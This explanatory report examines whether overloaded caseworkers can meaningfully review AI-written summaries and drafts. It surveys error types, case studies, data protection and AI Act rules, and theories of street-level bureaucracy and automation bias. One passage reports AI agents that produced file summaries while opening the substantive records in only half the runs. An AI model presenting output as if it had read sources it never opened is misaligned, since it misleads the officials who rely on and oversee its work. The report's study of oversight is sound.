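# Human review of generative AI in public agencies under frontline workloads

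## What an official is asked to check

Public agencies have begun to use generative AI, software that writes text on request, for the paperwork of individual cases. The large language models behind it summarise interviews, draft letters and case notes, and answer staff questions about policy. Agencies usually require an official to check the result, but it is not yet clear whether officials with heavy caseloads still catch errors.

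In the United Kingdom, for example, a decision-maker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, grants or refuses an asylum claim partly on the basis of an interview with the claimant. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A language model produces a short summary of it, which in the pilot version gave no references to the transcript. Suppose the summary records that the claimant fled after a militia threatened her, but omits that she first went to the police, who turned her away. Nothing in the summary would prompt the decision-maker to look for this fact, yet it may decide the claim, because refugee status depends partly on whether her own state could have protected her.

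Home Office minister Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). An official who does this will come across the police visit, but one who is behind on her cases may skim the transcript and use the summary to judge what matters in it.

### The vocabulary of review

The decision-maker in this example is a frontline official, a public employee who handles individual cases, such as a caseworker, adjudicator or social worker. The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucracy" for public services whose frontline staff have discretion, too many cases and too little time. These staff decide what a policy means in practice for each person they deal with, and heavy caseloads push them towards shortcuts.

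Human review requires an official to check an AI output before the agency uses it or turns it into a decision. It becomes rubber-stamping when the official approves outputs without the scrutiny that could have led to a different result. An official can rubber-stamp even a good summary, because the term describes how the official checked it.

Automation bias means following automated advice despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence because the advice is there. For example, an official might never open the transcript because the summary seems complete. Under-reliance means rejecting automated advice that is correct. It wastes the official's time and can harm the claimant if the rejected advice would have corrected a mistake.

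### Four uses and what a full check would take

To fully check a model's summary of evidence, an official must reread the source, because she cannot otherwise know what the summary omits. The summary was supposed to spare her this work, and it is most attractive when she has no time to do it. For example, Rickman (2025) notes in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that electronic care records often span decades, so practitioners cannot realistically review all of them.

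*Asylum*, an earlier answer to Parliament (Norris, 2025), described a planned assistant to help caseworkers draft the letters that tell claimants the outcome. The caseworker can check such a letter against the decision she has just made. A note of a home visit is harder to check. If the model drafts it from an audio recording that the agency does not keep, the social worker can check the note only against her memory of the meeting.

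Answers to policy questions seem the easiest to check, because a full check means opening the rule. The Home Office requires users of its policy search tool to go to the full country policy document, whatever the tool's answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which served business owners rather than officials, shows the danger of relying on the answer alone. It wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*). Anyone who opened the relevant law could have caught that error. It would be much harder to notice that an answer had left out a second rule that also applies.

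If the model recommends an outcome, the official can check it fully only by deciding the case afresh and comparing the results. Agencies tend to insist that their tools do not recommend outcomes, and the Home Office describes its own as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. The line between summarising and recommending is less firm than this suggests, because a summary that omits the police visit favours refusal without recommending it.

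### Why prose is harder to check than a score

Much of the older research on officials and algorithms concerns risk scores, which are numbers or categories that a statistical model assigns to a person or case. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, so auditors can see what raises a score. Auditors cannot check a language model this way. An outside company usually trains the model, and the agency cannot inspect the training data or how the model gets from input to output. The model can generate an explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not match the real basis of the output, and that its persuasive wording may increase automation bias.

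A score is a single claim about a family. An official can compare it with her own impression, but no document shows whether a 14 should have been a 9. A page of generated text contains dozens of claims, and she can check most of them against the file, one at a time. Generated text is therefore easier to verify in principle, but verifying it takes far more work in practice. Research on scores is relevant to how willing officials are to depart from a machine's advice, but much less relevant to whether they can find a mistake in a page of prose.

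Those mistakes take three forms. An invention is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is an important fact that the text leaves out. Slant is emphasis or tone that distorts the overall picture, even though each sentence may be defensible.

In medicine, where researchers have studied AI summaries most closely, omissions appear to be more common than inventions, though inventions have attracted more attention. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 inventions. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries from emergency departments, in which 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained inventions. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and software picked out important-looking sentences from the records that the summaries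 did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed these sentences, and the summaries had a mean of 5.6 meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one of them. Because the clinicians were shown the possible omissions, this figure measures how much was missing, not how much a busy reader would have noticed.

Lin and colleagues also explain why omissions are hard to check. A reader can find inventions by looking for support for each claim in the summary. An omission leaves no claim to check, so she has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary covers them.

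The little evidence available does not show that people catch inventions much more often than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects the published figures for clinical notes. In one experiment with planted errors, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. None of these readers were caseworkers, but the figures suggest that trained professionals miss about half or more of what is wrong, and that they do poorly with inventions as well as omissions.

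Language models used as reviewers do catch wrong entries more often than missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models draft answer lists to correct, some with wrong entries added and some with right entries removed. The two smaller models, from the Qwen2.5 family, caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the removals. The largest recovered 38% of the removals but also proposed more than five unsupported additions per error-free list. An agency that has one model check another should expect trouble with omissions in particular, though the models tested are older and the task was about word meanings, which is very different from reviewing case files.

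Slant may be the hardest of the three to see. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London local authority's records and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Care services allocate help according to need, so the difference could affect who gets it. Rickman could detect it because he had both versions of every case, but a social worker reading a single summary of a woman's case may find nothing in it to correct.

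A model's fluency makes checking harder. A colleague who is unsure of a point will often hedge or leave a query in the margin, but a model tends to state guesses as confidently as facts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students described false AI answers as "convincing", "specific" and "logical", and accepted them without checking. Students' recollections are weak evidence about officials, who have training and a duty to check. But officials, like the students, have no visible sign of doubt to alert them.

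### Two studies of models on casework

Two studies tested language models on real public-sector records. They show the kinds of error a reviewer would face, but not how often officials would catch them, because neither study observed officials reviewing the output.

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency. Each family there has a service plan listing agreed goals and activities, and caseworkers write a note of every contact. The researchers had the small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether it showed progress on a given activity. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand, and took the doubtful ones to two colleagues at the agency.

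The model did best on short cases. Moon and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases of up to 145 days, 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest cases. The model wrongly identified progress in 47% of the notes that contained none in the 233-to-387-day group, compared with 27% in the shortest cases. The longest cases averaged about 124 notes, or some 30,000 words, compared with 21 notes and 5,000 words for the shortest. A reviewer would therefore encounter more errors in the files that take longest to check.

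Some of the errors were plain failures. For instance, the model did not connect a hospital's acronym and a psychiatric form with a goal about mental health treatment. Other cases were not clearly errors. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker unwillingly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's own staff could see reasons both to count this as progress and not to. In such a case, a reviewer may disagree with the model without either being wrong, so no one can score the reviewer's check as right or wrong.

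In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied AI recommendations. They gave two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat, the questionnaire answers of homeless households in St. Louis and had them judge, pair by pair, which household should have priority for housing support. They built a full ranking from each model's judgments, then repeated the procedure. A consistent model's two rankings would correlate at close to 1, but the actual correlations ran from 0.03 to 0.48. Each ranking drew on about 40% of the possible pairs, so sampling may explain some of the disagreement but is unlikely to explain most of it. The rankings also bore almost no relation to the vulnerability scores that the city's services use.

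An official who received one of these rankings could not tell that a second run would have produced a different one, and could not easily establish which was right. The city's existing scores were themselves weak predictors of which households went on to receive intensive help, and for families and young people they did little better than chance.

Pokharel and colleagues also tried eight other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on ten published pairs of households. These models mostly gave the same answers when asked again, but they differed from one another, and from pair to pair, in whether they favoured the household at higher or lower risk of becoming homeless again. The instability between runs found in two small models should therefore not be generalised to all language models.

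Newer models are much stronger than any of these, so the error rates in both studies no longer reflect what the best systems do. The rates are still relevant to agencies because both teams chose small models to keep confidential records on local machines, and a public body may be under the same constraint. A better model would probably have recognised the hospital's acronym, but it could not have settled whether the reluctant mediator counted.

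### What would count as a working check

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that the reviewing official changes or rejects. It is easily confused with the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the official notices. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a material error, meaning a mistake or omission that could change how the agency decides or records the case. If officials amend 100 summaries, the override rate is 10% whichever ones they amend. The detection rate is 100% if they amended the 100 with errors, but zero if they only reworded sound summaries and passed all the faulty ones. An agency can calculate the override rate from its computer logs, but measuring the detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, either by planting errors in advance or by having specialists check the outputs against the source.

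What reaches the claimant depends on both the model and the reviewer:

share of cases left with a material error = share of outputs with a material error × (1 − detection rate)

If 10% of summaries contained a material error and officials caught one third of those errors, about 6.7% of cases would go forward with a material error, even if an official had signed every one. One third is the top of the range for physicians in the planted-error experiment.

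Human review should therefore be judged by whether officials catch a useful share of material errors at the caseloads they carry, not by whether they sign. The share needed depends on the stakes, and is higher for an asylum refusal than for an appointment letter. It also depends on what the official would have done without the tool. With the same hour and only the transcript, she might also have missed the police visit on page 37.

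## What the rules require of the reviewer

Most rules on human review specify the authority and training a reviewer must have, and sometimes the material she must consider. They rarely cover her working conditions. None of the main European, British or North American rules sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. One official document, a British audit checklist, mentions caseload, but it does not have the force of law.

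### Decisions made "solely" by machine

The best-known rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. A refusal of asylum or benefits clearly has such effects. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has to involve a person enough that the decision is not solely automated, but the article does not specify how that person should review it.

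European data protection regulators state in joint guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a recent Austrian ruling in which the court gave weight to the training of advisers in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion of the outcome with the person concerned, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions. An agency could show a court all of this without knowing how many wrong results its advisers had let through.

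In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would meet her payments, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed, because otherwise the woman would have had nobody to question. The agency would have made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score. Since this ruling, a court has to ask how far the person who signed a decision relied on the machine, not just whether someone signed it, although the judges set no threshold for "strongly".

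### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

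The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so special justification is now necessary mainly when a solely automated decision uses sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. Asylum claims and care assessments contain a lot of such data, but many other public decisions do not. For those other decisions, an agency can decide without an official and offer safeguards afterwards, by informing people about the decision, letting them contest it, and providing human intervention if they request it. Shoosmiths expects agencies to lose much of their incentive to involve a person before the decision.

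The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has tried to specify what "meaningful" requires. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision at a stage when the review can affect the result, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was ...". She should do all this for every decision before the agency applies it, and the agency should record how. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement.

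An official's authority and training do not depend on how many cases are waiting, but assessing each decision and considering the data take time, which the criteria do not mention. The only time limit in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives an organisation one month to respond when someone challenges a solely automated decision, with two more months for complex requests. This protects the person from a long wait but does not ensure that the reviewer has enough time with the file.

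The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take that code into account. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so there is a practical need for guidance.

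### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU AI Act describes the reviewer's powers in more detail and explicitly mentions automation bias. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in migration and essential public services. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of such a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

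The provider must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly where the system supplies "information or recommendations" for human decisions. That phrase is broad enough to include a case summary. But awareness is a modest goal, because a provider could cite an on-screen warning as compliance whether or not it helped officials catch more errors.

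The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". On a generous reading, "support" could include enough time. The next paragraph, which activeMind.legal's *Article 26* reproduces, makes that harder to enforce because it leaves the agency free "to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out oversight.

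The Act sets a specific amount of checking for only one situation. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state may waive the second check by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers migration and access to essential services. Systems already on the market before the rules start to apply have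 a grace period, which ends in August 2030 for those intended for public authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus also softened a separate duty, so organisations that previously had to ensure their staff were sufficiently literate in AI now have to take measures to support that literacy.

### Canada and the United States

For federal decisions with a likely high or very high impact, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires human intervention at specific points and a human to make the final decision, as Green (2022) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

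US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must train the staff who operate these systems, provide suitable human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. The agency decides how many staff this takes and how long each of them should spend on a case.

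Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green lists this law among the policies that require reviewers to have the competence and authority to override the system. According to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have been building broader frameworks from inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review requirements. Spatola, a social psychologist, criticises the debate about such rules for centring on whether an official can technically intervene. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a tool's failures after repeated use.

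### A checklist that mentions caseload

Among these documents, only the ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, addresses working conditions. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks, and to log each override with the reasons for it. It also suggests mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

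Of the methods in these documents, mystery shopping comes closest to measuring a detection rate. An agency could adapt it by planting known omissions in a few summaries each month and counting how many its officials noticed. The log would give only an override rate. The ICO gives no figure for a manageable caseload and sets no pass mark for reviewers, but this checklist, unlike the statutes, gives an auditor a reason to ask how many cases each official reviews in a day.

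### When the output is a summary

Rules about decisions are easier to apply to a score or a recommendation than to a page of prose. The ICO defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. It adds that not everything a system produces is a decision. A summary of an asylum interview need not reach any conclusion about the claim. Shoosmiths distinguishes AI used for data analysis and translation from AI used for decision-making, and warns that the rules on automated decisions will not cover every use. On this view, the only decision in the asylum case is the official's refusal.

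SCHUFA gives claimants their best argument for examining what happened before the official's decision. If an official draws strongly on a summary, a court might hold that the machine in effect made the decision when it produced the summary. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA's score was a prediction about one person, and a low score led to refusal in almost every case. An incomplete summary is less closely linked to the outcome. British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

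Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system is not high-risk if, for instance, it only prepares material for a later assessment and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. A company selling a summarising tool therefore has an interest in calling it preparatory. Whether that is accurate depends on how officials use the tool, and a busy office may come to rely on it far more than the company intended. An American agency could similarly argue under M-25-21 that the official's own assessment was the principal basis for the decision.

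Even a rule that applies can fail to cover omitted information. The ICO wants reviewers to consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based". For a risk score, those include the fields that went into the model. But if the asylum official refuses the claim after reading only the summary, which omits the police visit, the criterion read literally does not cover the visit, because she could not have based her decision on something she did not know about. The ICO's advice on reviews after a solely automated decision is better here. It tells organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, which would include the transcript. But this advice does not apply to a decision that already had meaningful human involvement.

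The Home Office's instruction to read all the evidence and case notes is stricter than the data protection rules, but neither specifies how long the reading should take.

### Green's two objections

Ben Green's survey, published before public agencies began to use generative AI widely, covers 41 policy documents. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by their central principle. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, including Canada's directive and all ten documents on the American tools. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

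Green finds three ideas of what "meaningful" review involves in those seven policies. The reviewer must understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output, and be able to disagree with the system. None of the seven policies gives a standard for telling meaningful review from token review.

Green's first objection is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because an official already makes the final decision with most high-stakes government tools, and the letter of the law allows that official's role to be nominal. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and Green cites studies in which they rejected good advice and followed bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations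 of how a system works can increase trust in it even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. However, Green notes that staff using the Allegheny child welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions and matches. Green argues in part that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one, especially when the algorithm predicts better than the reviewer. An official who can check generated text against a transcript does not face that problem. For generated text, the first objection is therefore mainly about whether reviewers have enough time, which the legal texts leave to the agency.

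Green's second objection is that requiring human review makes flawed tools look acceptable. He discusses *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score that must not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing.

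AI summaries raise the same difficulty, because officials who follow the Home Office's instruction can save little reading. A conscientious official might still use a summary as an outline to read faster, or to check her notes. But an agency cannot count the hours saved by not reading as a benefit of the tool and also cite full reading as its safeguard.

Green also argues that review requirements move blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the leaders who chose such a system were more responsible than the staff who used it. He would require agencies to justify a tool with evidence and win public approval for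 it before adopting it.

### What a claimant gains from the duty

A duty can help the people it is meant to protect even if officials often fail to perform it. Under UK data protection law, according to Shoosmiths, someone harmed by a breach can complain to the ICO and claim compensation, and the ICO can impose fines. These claims are against the organisation that controls the data, not the caseworker, though the caseworker may still be blamed inside the office, as the Detroit detective was.

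The word "meaningful" is vague, but it helps her here. If the agency's records show that the official opened the summary but never the transcript, her lawyer can argue that a machine in substance made the decision and that the agency owed her the safeguards for automated decisions. She may also be able to rely on ordinary administrative law, under which a court can set aside a decision if the official ignored relevant evidence. Without any duty of review, the agency could answer that no official had to read the transcript.

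Green replies that a right to human intervention puts the burden on individuals after the harm has happened, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. Generated text adds to that burden. The duty to tell people about an automated decision applies only if the decision was solely automated, so a claimant whose case was signed by an official may never learn that a model summarised her interview. A request for her personal data might turn up the summary, if the agency kept it. If she also discovers that the official had twelve minutes for the whole case, the court has no rule for deciding whether that was too little time.

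## What theory predicts when caseloads are heavy

The law lets each agency decide how much time a reviewer gets for a case. When that time is too short, the official has to choose what to leave undone. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, explained how frontline staff make that choice. He compared American teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and legal aid lawyers, and argued that these very different jobs share working conditions that lead to similar habits.

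### Why overloaded staff take shortcuts

In Lipsky's account, frontline staff never have enough time or colleagues to do everything their job requires. Their goals are vague or conflict, and managers find it hard to measure how well staff meet them. Most clients cannot go elsewhere, so staff do not depend on their good opinion. Demand for the service tends to grow to match whatever the agency supplies.

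The point about demand matters most for AI, because agencies adopt these tools to save time. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway outside New York. Engineers added lanes to relieve rush-hour jams, but more people then chose to drive, and the journey soon took as long as before. Adding judges does not necessarily shorten court delays either, because the court may then tolerate more delaying tactics from lawyers. Similarly, relieving staff of routine chores does not necessarily ease the pressure on them, so a tool that drafts case notes in seconds may leave an office just as hurried, with more cases passing through it.

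Conflicting goals add to the pressure to hurry. An asylum caseworker is supposed to decide quickly and get every decision right. Her manager can count her decisions each week but cannot easily see how well she read the evidence, so she is more likely to be held accountable for working slowly than for reading carelessly.

Staff cope by changing both their work and their expectations. They ration the service, for example by making people wait or telling them less about what is available. They sort clients into familiar types and handle each type in a standard way. They also lower their idea of what the job demands and what some clients deserve, which makes the gap between ideal and practice easier to accept. Lipsky writes that most of them try to do a good job and believe they are doing the best they can in the circumstances.

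Routines can hide facts that should change a decision. Lipsky reports a study by Carl Hosticka of legal aid lawyers, who had good professional reason to listen to their clients. In interviews that averaged 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted 10.4 times on average and the clients 3.8 times. The lawyers worked through a form for the expected type of case, so unusual facts had little chance to come up, and the lawyers took their absence as confirmation that the cases were all alike. A summarising tool with fixed headings could hide facts in the same way. If the template has a heading for threats but none for attempts to get help, the claimant's visit to the police has no obvious place in it.

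Lipsky limits the theory to offices where these conditions hold. He expects that legal aid lawyers would behave differently if their office let them take only four or five cases at a time. He does not say at what caseload the shortcuts begin, so an agency can use his book to predict the direction in which pressure pushes people, but not to decide whether 20 cases a week is too many.

### Why staff would ration checking too

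Theory predicts that heavy caseloads will discourage officials from checking AI summaries. Comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript takes time that an official also needs for interviews, letters and the next claim, and she cannot know in advance which summaries contain an error. Lipsky observes that frontline staff often have to act before they can even consider whether looking for more information would be worth the effort. Opening the transcript is certain to take up her time today, while any benefit is uncertain and goes to a claimant who may never learn that a summary existed. Late decisions also appear in the office's figures, but unnoticed omissions do not.

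An official in this position can be expected to check some outputs thoroughly, glance at others and sign the rest. Lipsky lists "rubber-stamping" among the practices by which staff save their own time. Elsewhere he mentions judges who informally leave sentencing decisions to probation officers. This shortcut is more dangerous with a language model than with a probation officer, who has met the defendant and can be asked about the recommendation.

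Staff would probably check some kinds of cases more thoroughly than others. Those who cannot do their best for everyone tend to do it for a few, and Lipsky found that they prefer clients who cooperate or seem likely to respond to help. These preferences often reflect wider social prejudices. An official might open the transcript when a sympathetic claimant's summary looks thin, but accept a summary unchecked when it matches her idea of a weak claim. Researchers call the second habit selective adherence, which means following automated advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. Long files are also tempting to skim because they take the most time to check, although Moon and colleagues' model did worse on longer child welfare cases than on the shortest ones.

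Not all frontline workers cope by taking shortcuts. For *Automatically prepared*, Jørring (2025) spent more than 80 hours observing Danish employment services and interviewed 25 people there about automatically generated descriptions of clients. Some frontline workers used the descriptions to simplify their work, some did additional work because of them, and some adapted to the situation. Interviews and observation on this scale can show that all three responses occur, but not how common each one is or which catches the most errors. They do rule out the crudest version of the prediction, that every busy official accepts what is on the screen.

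### From the street to the screen

Lipsky's officials had wide discretion, and he thought human services needed judgments no machine could replace. Twenty years later, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers had already taken over much of that judgment in large agencies. They traced the change in student grants and traffic fines.

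The officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the department installed its first computers, which stored records and printed letters. Automating each step forced the department to standardise the step before, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. They were still formally responsible for assessing every application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis "they merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

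Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "screen-level" when staff still handle cases but use software that guides them. In a "system-level" agency, computers decide routine cases, and the people who turn the law into code make the important choices. Human review of AI output belongs to the screen-level stage. In the grants office, that stage became nominal while officials were still formally responsible, and the agency then abolished it.

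This did not necessarily harm students. Under the old system, an official might give a young woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes turned down a student he had seen arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Those systems applied fixed rules, so programmers could correct a mistake once for everybody. A language model has no fixed rule for what a summary must include, so pressing the button on generated text is riskier than pressing it on a grant calculation was.

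The Dutch argument also fits a particular kind of work, in which agencies make thousands of similar decisions under laws with an if/then structure. The update, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. It makes no such claim for social work, policing, schools or courts. Generative AI may extend the screen-level stage to some of these services, because it can process interviews and case notes that a decision tree cannot.

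Generative AI also complicates the question of who has discretion. A language model makes choices that neither its designers nor the official specified, such as which facts to put in a summary. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, argue that an AI agent, a model that can open files and take actions, faces the same open choices as a caseworker but lacks her professional norms and local knowledge. They put ten models into simulated public-service workplaces and told them to write a short summary of the files in a directory. The agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the substantive records in only half. Some may have taken the instruction as a request for a list of files, and many of the models were small or old. Even so, an official should not assume that a model that wrote a summary has read the source.

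Other scholars doubt that technology takes discretion away from frontline staff at all. *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (Buffat, 2015) contrasts that claim, the "curtailment thesis", with an "enablement thesis" that technology also gives frontline workers new means of action. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which discretion survived computerisation but became hidden. Staff can still influence a result through how they interpret and enter the facts. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that a digital tool gave frontline workers more information about people's situations, but they used it only partly and kept to their traditional way of dealing with clients.

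In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors and found that automation made them feel they had less discretion and apply rules more strictly. It also made them take more account of other people's views, such as those of fellow inspectors, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain either change in behaviour, and de Boer and Raaphorst concluded that they had no empirical evidence for curtailment. The survey measured how free inspectors felt, which may differ from how free they were.

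Busch and Henriksen's (2018) review, *Digital discretion*, suggests that computerised discretion can strengthen ethical and democratic values but can weaken professional and relational ones.

Human review can fail whether software curtails or widens an official's discretion, so the dispute matters less for review than it first appears. An official with less discretion may be unable to depart from the output, while one with more can depart from it but can also decide not to check it. A caseworker who no longer has to type up her interviews could spend the time she saves checking the transcript, unless her manager assigns her more interviews.

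### Why people miss errors they are looking for

An official who intends to check everything may still miss a lot. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained part of the reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they think a machine will run it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little changes.

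Skills also fade without practice. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand will be less able to do so in an emergency, when the task is hardest. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who no longer writes summaries may gradually lose her sense of what a good one contains. Bainbridge also doubted that record keeping would hold an operator's attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Agencies face the same problem when they ask officials to tick a box confirming that they have read the evidence.

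The analogy with control rooms is limited, because a caseworker does not have to react within seconds and can return to the transcript later. Her job is more like the operator's in the work that automation leaves to her. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes staff who still do much of the work that computers were meant to take over, and who also correct the computers' mistakes. It cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said that AI had made parts of their job harder and added to their workload in at least one way. That figure does not show whether AI increased their total workload, since the same workers may have saved time elsewhere.

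In a 2010 review of research on automated aids, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, from automation bias in decisions, and traced both to how people divide their attention. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises their finding that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load.

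Officials have limited attention, and a ringing phone or an approaching deadline is harder to ignore than an unread transcript. Each time an official relies on the summary without reading the transcript and nothing seems to go wrong, she has a little more reason to do it again. The summary may have been wrong, but she would rarely find out. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts as well as novices are susceptible to this complacency, and that practice alone does not remove it. In the laboratory, it appeared when people had other tasks to do at the same time. A trial in which officials do nothing but check summaries is therefore likely to overstate how many errors they catch in their normal work.

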